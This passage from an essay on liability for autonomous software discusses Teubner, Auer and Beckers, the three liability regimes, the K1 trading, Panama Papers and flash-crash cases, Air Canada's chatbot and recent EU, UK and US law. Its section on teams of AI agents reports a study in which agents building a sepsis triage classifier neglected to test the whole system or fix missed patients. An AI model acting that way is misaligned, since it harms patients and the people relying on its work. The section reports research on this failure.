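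Knowledge of facts is harder to handle, because under section 166 of the German Civil Code the agent's knowledge generally counts, not the principal's. If B2C2 had used an autonomous program as its agent under German law, the court would have had to ask whether the program knew that the buyers were mistaken. Teubner's 2019 summary does not address this problem. His later book with Anna Beckers, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, keeps the agency solution and has a section on substitutes for mental elements.

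The other function is to perform an existing contract. Suppose a supplier promises the dental practice a delivery of anaesthetic by Friday and leaves the scheduling to a clerk. The clerk carelessly puts the order at the bottom of the pile, and the practice has to cancel a day's appointments. Under section 278 of the Civil Code, the supplier is responsible for the clerk's fault as if it were its own, even if it chose and supervised the clerk well.

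Now suppose scheduling software makes the same error. The prevailing view is that software cannot act, so it cannot be a helper under section 278, and the practice can recover only if the supplier itself did something wrong. A supplier that bought a reputable program, tested it and kept it up to date may be able to show that it did nothing wrong, in which case the practice bears the loss.

Teubner argues from equal treatment that a principal who would be liable for a human helper cannot escape liability by giving the same task to software. He therefore wants the law to recognise autonomous software as a helper, which he believes requires limited legal capacity. The principal would then be liable whenever the software breached the contract, even if the principal had been careful. The argument is a good one because it compares two customers with the same contract and the same loss, who differ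 only in whether a person or software did the work, which neither of them chose.

### Auer's objections

Teubner's summary appeared on the legal website Verfassungsblog on 30 September 2019, with a reply by the legal theorist Marietta Auer. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Auer (2019) argues that partial legal capacity is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks Teubner describes.

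She first argues that a court need not give software legal capacity just because social theorists describe it as an actor. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and gives it no new status. She adds that if every genuine social system had to bear rights, ecosystems would have to as well, and she would rather see forests, ponds and mudflats get legal capacity.

Teubner accepts part of this, since he too holds that law applies its own test for actors. But he writes that when people delegate decisions to software, the law must recognise the software's capacity to act, and his sociology does not support so strong a claim.

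The sociologist Alfons Bora defended Teubner the next day. In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, Bora (2019) accepts his colleague Florian Muhle's criticism that actor-network theory leaves its notion of an actor empty, and looks for a better one in language. Words such as "I" and "you" change their reference when the speaker changes. If software can take its turn in a conversation so that "I" refers to it, people have an address to which they can attribute what it communicates, and whether it has a will no longer matters. This account fits fairly well with a negotiating program that writes "I can offer €11". But a human clerk also writes "I", both when deciding on an offer and when passing on the boss's, so the pronoun does not show whose declaration it is.

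Auer also rejects Teubner's idea of autonomy. In private law, she argues, the word means the ability to shape one's own affairs by legal means and on one's own responsibility, for instance by making contracts. She regards unpredictable decisions as only a technical risk, of a kind that also exists in construction and road traffic. She holds that only human beings have dignity, and that there is nothing to ban because in law only human beings make autonomous decisions. She misreports one of Teubner's conditions, though this does not affect her argument. She writes as if nobody could correct the software's decisions afterwards, but Teubner wrote that a programmer can only correct them afterwards.

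Auer is right that being unpredictable is different from running one's own affairs, but an agent need not be able to run its own affairs. Under section 165 of the Civil Code, a ten-year-old can make a binding purchase as someone else's agent, although the child would usually need a parent's consent to make the same purchase for itself. German law therefore accepts agents with less autonomy than Auer describes. But the child understands what buying something means, so the dispute is again about whether an agent needs awareness.

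Auer argues that Teubner's reasoning here is circular, and compares it to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. An analogy with agency requires software to resemble an agent, who knowingly makes a declaration of their own. Software lacks that awareness, and Teubner relies on the analogy itself to supply it. Auer argues that an objective test doesn't solve the problem, because it would require a social convention of treating software's output as the software's own declaration, and she sees no evidence of one. The flight-booking judgment supports her, since the court held that customers should read an automatic confirmation as the airline's statement. The drafters of section 14 of the US Act took the same view of electronic agents. Teubner can reply that the booking system was not autonomous, but he cites no case in which people treated an autonomous program's offer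 as coming from anyone but the firm behind it.

Auer also objects that software lacks an incentive that keeps other agents within their instructions. An agent who signs without authority can be personally liable to the other party, but software has no reason to fear liability. She would therefore program it not to exceed its instructions. The dental practice's €500 spending limit is an example. This works for limits that someone can state in advance, but less well for a vague instruction such as "buy only what we need".

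Teubner wanted the principal to pay, and principals do respond to the threat of liability. He never proposed to deter the software. Under agency law, when a principal disowns an unauthorised order, the seller can turn to a human agent for the loss, but software has no money to pay such a claim. Teubner does not discuss this consequence in the summary. The prevailing view may protect the seller better here, because it treats the order as the practice's own.

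Finally, Auer argues that not every uncompensated loss is a gap in the law. Contract law generally makes people pay only for breaches they are responsible for. Most accidental losses stay with whoever suffers them, because people would otherwise become too cautious to do business. She expects courts to develop stricter duties of care for those who program and use software, and to adjust the burden of proof.

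This is persuasive about accidents in general, but it does not resolve the case of the late anaesthetic, where the customer would have had a claim if a clerk had made the same error. Auer answers that the comparison fails because a clerk may fear having to reimburse the employer, and software cannot. But deterring careless helpers is only one purpose of making principals answer for them. Discussing similar rules for businesses, Gruber explains that owners may profit from dividing up work but may not use the division to shift responsibility onto others. This reason applies to software as much as to staff. It also suggests that Teubner asks for more than he needs, because a legislature could extend section 278 to software in a single sentence without giving the software any legal capacity.

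## A trading loss, a false accusation and a market crash: who pays under three liability regimes

The practice waiting for its anaesthetic has a contract with the supplier, but many people harmed by software have no contract with anyone involved. Teubner and Anna Beckers, a private-law scholar at Maastricht, therefore extended the argument to all kinds of damage in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which appeared in German in 2024. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023), Beckers and Teubner present the scheme through three cases in which, they say, existing law leaves the victim with nothing.

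The regimes apply in a fixed order. If a single program made a wrongful decision, its user pays. If people and software decided together and nobody can separate their contributions, the members of their network pay. If neither rule applies because many connected programs did the damage, an industry fund pays. The software's legal status also changes, from an actant with partial legal capacity in the first regime to a member of an association in the second and merely part of a pool of risks in the third.

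### The trading program

In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for the company VWM using an AI system on a supercomputer named K1. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) describes the arrangement from the parties' court filings. VWM wanted trading without human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias. K1 was supposed to predict investors' mood from news and social media. It also set the stop-losses, orders that close a position automatically if the price moves too far the wrong way. Live trading began in December 2017, and on 14 February 2018 the account lost about $20 million.

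Beckers and Teubner put K1 under the first regime, vicarious liability. Someone must have delegated a task that requires autonomous decisions, in Teubner's earlier sense of "autonomous". The program must have acted wrongfully, its act must breach a duty of care, and the breach must have caused the damage. The user then pays, even if they were careful. Ordinary rules of compensation apply, so the victim can recover purely financial losses such as K1's.

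Wrongfulness is the difficult condition here. Beckers and Teubner call the stop-loss order unlawful but give no argument for this. Careful managers also use stop-losses to limit losses, and they can still lose $20 million. VWM would have had to show that a competent manager with K1's information would have set the order differently. That comparison is hard to apply to K1, which was marketed as not trading the way people do.

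Tyndaris sued first, claiming about $3 million in unpaid fees in the English High Court, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses of about $22 million. The article instead describes the investor suing the broker for $23 million. VWM argued that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The parties disagreed about how K1 worked, how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested it and whether a prudent manager would have used it that way. They settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no court decided these questions. VWM might well have won under existing law by proving that people at Tyndaris had made false statements.

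### The false accusation

In 2016, an international group of journalists used the Panama Papers, millions of documents from a Panamanian law firm, to expose hidden offshore wealth. Software labelled and selected documents, and journalists reviewed the results. Beckers and Teubner imagine that the investigation wrongly accuses an innocent party. In their example, the software works as programmed and the journalists check its output diligently, so nobody can identify a single wrongful act.

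Under the second regime, a court attributes the accusation to the hybrid of journalists and software, so the victim doesn't have to prove who or what went wrong. The victim then has a claim against the network's central member, normally the software's producer. The producer can recover from the other members according to how much each one benefited from the network and controlled it. If the court awards €100,000, a producer that received a small licence fee and had no say in the investigation might recover €80,000 from the news organisation. If the news organisation is bankrupt, the producer bears the full €100,000.

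When they return to the case, however, Beckers and Teubner say that the central member could be the news organisation. The victim needs to know which member is central before suing. It was already unclear in 2006 who belongs to a hybrid, and the hybrid's legal form is still unsettled. In a 2023 review, García-Micó reads the book as giving limited capacity to the network itself. The article considers that option for the future but prefers to treat the software as one node in a network whose members pay.

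The example has a more serious problem, which is that many legal systems deliberately protect journalists who publish a false accusation after careful work. English law gives publishers a defence if they reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, and in the United States a claimant generally has to prove at least negligence. A careful team working without software would therefore often owe nothing for the same mistake. The victim here would gain a claim because software did some of the work, which goes beyond Teubner's best argument for vicarious liability, that customers should not lose a claim because software did the work. A court could extend the journalists' defences to the hybrid, but then the victim would often go uncompensated.

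### The market crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Prosecutors later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader who had used "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel and profiting when other people's programs react to them. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but they attribute most of the damage to high-speed trading programs so alike that they reinforced one another's moves.

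These programs form a crowd because they interacted by chance and no person could intervene in time. The proposed remedy is a fund under the financial regulator, modelled on the American Superfund for cleaning up toxic waste. Users and producers of trading software would pay a small market-access fee based on their market share. After a crash, the regulator could also order the firms best able to fix the problem to do so, for instance by slowing down their programs.

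The fund would pay only if the connected programs had broken a law or a trading rule, because otherwise it would insure every investor against falling prices. But Beckers and Teubner describe a crowd as programs that each act correctly and cause damage only together, and the fund would pay nothing if all of them kept to the rules. If Sarao's program broke a rule, there is a person to sue, and Beckers and Teubner write that human involvement moves a case into one of the first two regimes.

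The fund would still be useful if the culprit could not pay for damage on that scale. It would also work where a rule covers the combined effect of many programs. EU law comes close to such a rule, because it requires trading firms to prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now often work in organised teams, which fit none of the three cases neatly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. One task was to build a classifier for choosing which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The classifier had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to sacrifice one.

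With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' classifiers had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of classifiers built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole classifier, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This explanation worked less well on a second task, recommending news articles. The researchers tested only Claude models.

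These results support the idea that a group can do harm while its members do what they were told. Such a team is not a hybrid, since no person works in it, and it is too organised to be a crowd. The most sensible course is to treat it as a single agent of the firm that deployed it, which is also in a position to prevent the failure. On the sepsis task, teams returned to the single-agent range when one agent had authority over the safety of the whole system and every agent received a written safety specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

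The study also casts doubt on how often group failures are untraceable. The researchers had another model read every agent's transcript and mark which agents had tested the classifier and which had ignored a problem. Such records could hurt the user under Beckers and Teubner's scheme. If people had worked alongside the agents, clear logs might identify one program's wrongful decision, and the user would pay, but with poor logs that decision might look inseparable from the group's work, and the producer would pay first. The article has no rule to prevent this, though if a user kept no records, a court could presume that they would have counted against the user.

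### Why not strict liability?

Strict liability would avoid much of this sorting. Under it, a person pays for damage from a permitted but dangerous activity even if nobody acted wrongly, as car owners do in many countries. Beckers and Teubner object that this treats software as a dangerous object and ignores that it makes decisions. They say strict liability would make the manager in the K1 case pay for every loss, including losses from proper trades, and would lead to an excessive number of financial claims.

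That warning applies only to strict liability that covers financial loss. Beckers and Teubner complain, a page earlier, that strict liability usually compensates little beyond injury and damaged property. Under such a rule VWM would have received nothing, so the objection would be that the rule is too narrow.

For physical injury, strict liability is often better for the victim. Suppose a delivery robot swerves to avoid a child and hits a cyclist. A careful human driver might have done the same, so the swerve may not be wrongful, and vicarious liability would then give the cyclist nothing. Strict liability would make the robot's operator pay. Beckers and Teubner criticise lawmakers for protecting people from cars but not from hospital software. They have a point about unequal treatment, but it could equally support extending strict liability to the hospital.

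### Would legal status let people off?

Many critics fear that giving software any legal status will help people escape responsibility, and Air Canada's defence of its chatbot seemed to prove them right. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement fare after booking (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). But the famous suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's argument. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and had not explained why, according to the passage of the decision quoted by Sookman (2024).

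That argument gets agency law backwards, since principals are regularly liable for what their agents say. Partial legal capacity for the chatbot would therefore have weakened Air Canada's position. Under Beckers and Teubner's first regime, even a careful airline would have lost if the chatbot was autonomous enough for the regime to apply.

An e-person, by contrast, pays its own debts. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields protested in an open letter, and in 2020 Parliament proposed that the law should deny AI systems legal personality.

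Suppose a firm runs a thousand delivery robots, each an e-person with €10,000, and one of them causes injuries worth €300,000. The victim gets €10,000 and the firm keeps its profits. If the robots have only partial capacity, they own nothing and the firm owes the full €300,000, provided the robot acted wrongfully. Businesses can already limit their liability as in the first case by dividing their assets among several companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court would not hold the owner personally liable on the injured pedestrian's complaint as drafted. Compulsory insurance or a high minimum asset requirement would reduce the problem, but then the insurance would protect the victim and the e-person would add little.

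Beckers and Teubner reject e-persons for another reason. Full personality makes sense only for software that pursues its own interests, but current assistants act for someone else. In a hybrid, nobody can single out one responsible member, and in a crowd, the victim would have to find the e-person at fault among thousands.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. As a claim about who pays, this general objection is right about e-persons and mostly wrong about partial capacity. It is stronger as a moral claim, because a manager who can say that the program made the decision may feel less answerable for it, even if the company pays.

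### The user and the maker

Partial capacity can still protect the software's maker, because under the first regime the user is "exclusively" liable. Beckers and Teubner reason that whoever delegates a task accepts the risk of the delegate's decisions. Yet they criticise strict liability for burdening operators with risks that programmers and producers create. A small business using a large company's AI agent could make the same criticism of their rule.

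They also write that product liability "certainly remains applicable". The two statements are compatible if "exclusively" refers only to the risk of delegation. The user would then pay for harm caused by a sound program's wrong decision, and the maker for harm caused by a defective program. But if the system learns, a court may be unable to tell a wrong decision from a defect. If scheduling software wrongly puts urgent deliveries last, the bad decision may be the only evidence of a defect.

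The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases the overlap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A maker is liable for a defect without proof of fault, and courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. Unpredictable behaviour, which Teubner treats as a sign of autonomy, may therefore help establish a defect.

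The simplest solution would be to let the victim sue both the user and the maker, and leave them to divide the damages. That would drop the word "exclusively" but keep the regime's essential rule that users are liable even when they are careful. It would also help victims when the user is insolvent.

The first regime is still needed, however, because the directive provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover VWM's trading losses, the damaged reputation in the Panama Papers example or investors' losses in the flash crash.

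### The law in December 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of those losses. It would have helped people who sue for fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that the defendant's fault had caused the software's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss therefore still depend mainly on contracts and each country's rules about fault.

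Current English law does not allow the first regime, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements do not bind courts. According to its July statement, summarised in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), AI has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses one. If there is no fault, contractual promise or defective physical product, the victim generally bears the loss.

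This confirms Beckers and Teubner's claim that there is a gap, but rejects their way of closing it. English law may be able to close it through non-delegable duties, which the final statement discusses more than the draft did, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes. Someone who owes such a duty, such as a hospital to its patients, remains answerable when someone else does the work. If courts applied this to work done by software, they could reach much of Teubner's result without giving the software legal status.

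Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personality for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and criticises them for closing the matter permanently. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee as a fourth, though The Regulatory Review still listed its bill as pending in June 2026. Utah's law also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants and the weather, so a river there could not become a legal person as the Whanganui did. These laws exclude e-persons and probably partial capacity too, at least if courts regard it as a kind of personhood, but they would not stop a legislature from making users pay for their software's mistakes.

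Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026 to keep treating AI agents as legal objects and to register each one to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it worked, and whoever was responsible could revoke its authority. This would help most when an agent causes harm and nobody knows who runs it, which is likely to become common as agents from different firms deal with one another. It would have helped VWM less, because VWM already knew that its claim was against Tyndaris, and the court would still have had to decide whether K1's stop-loss order was a mistake.
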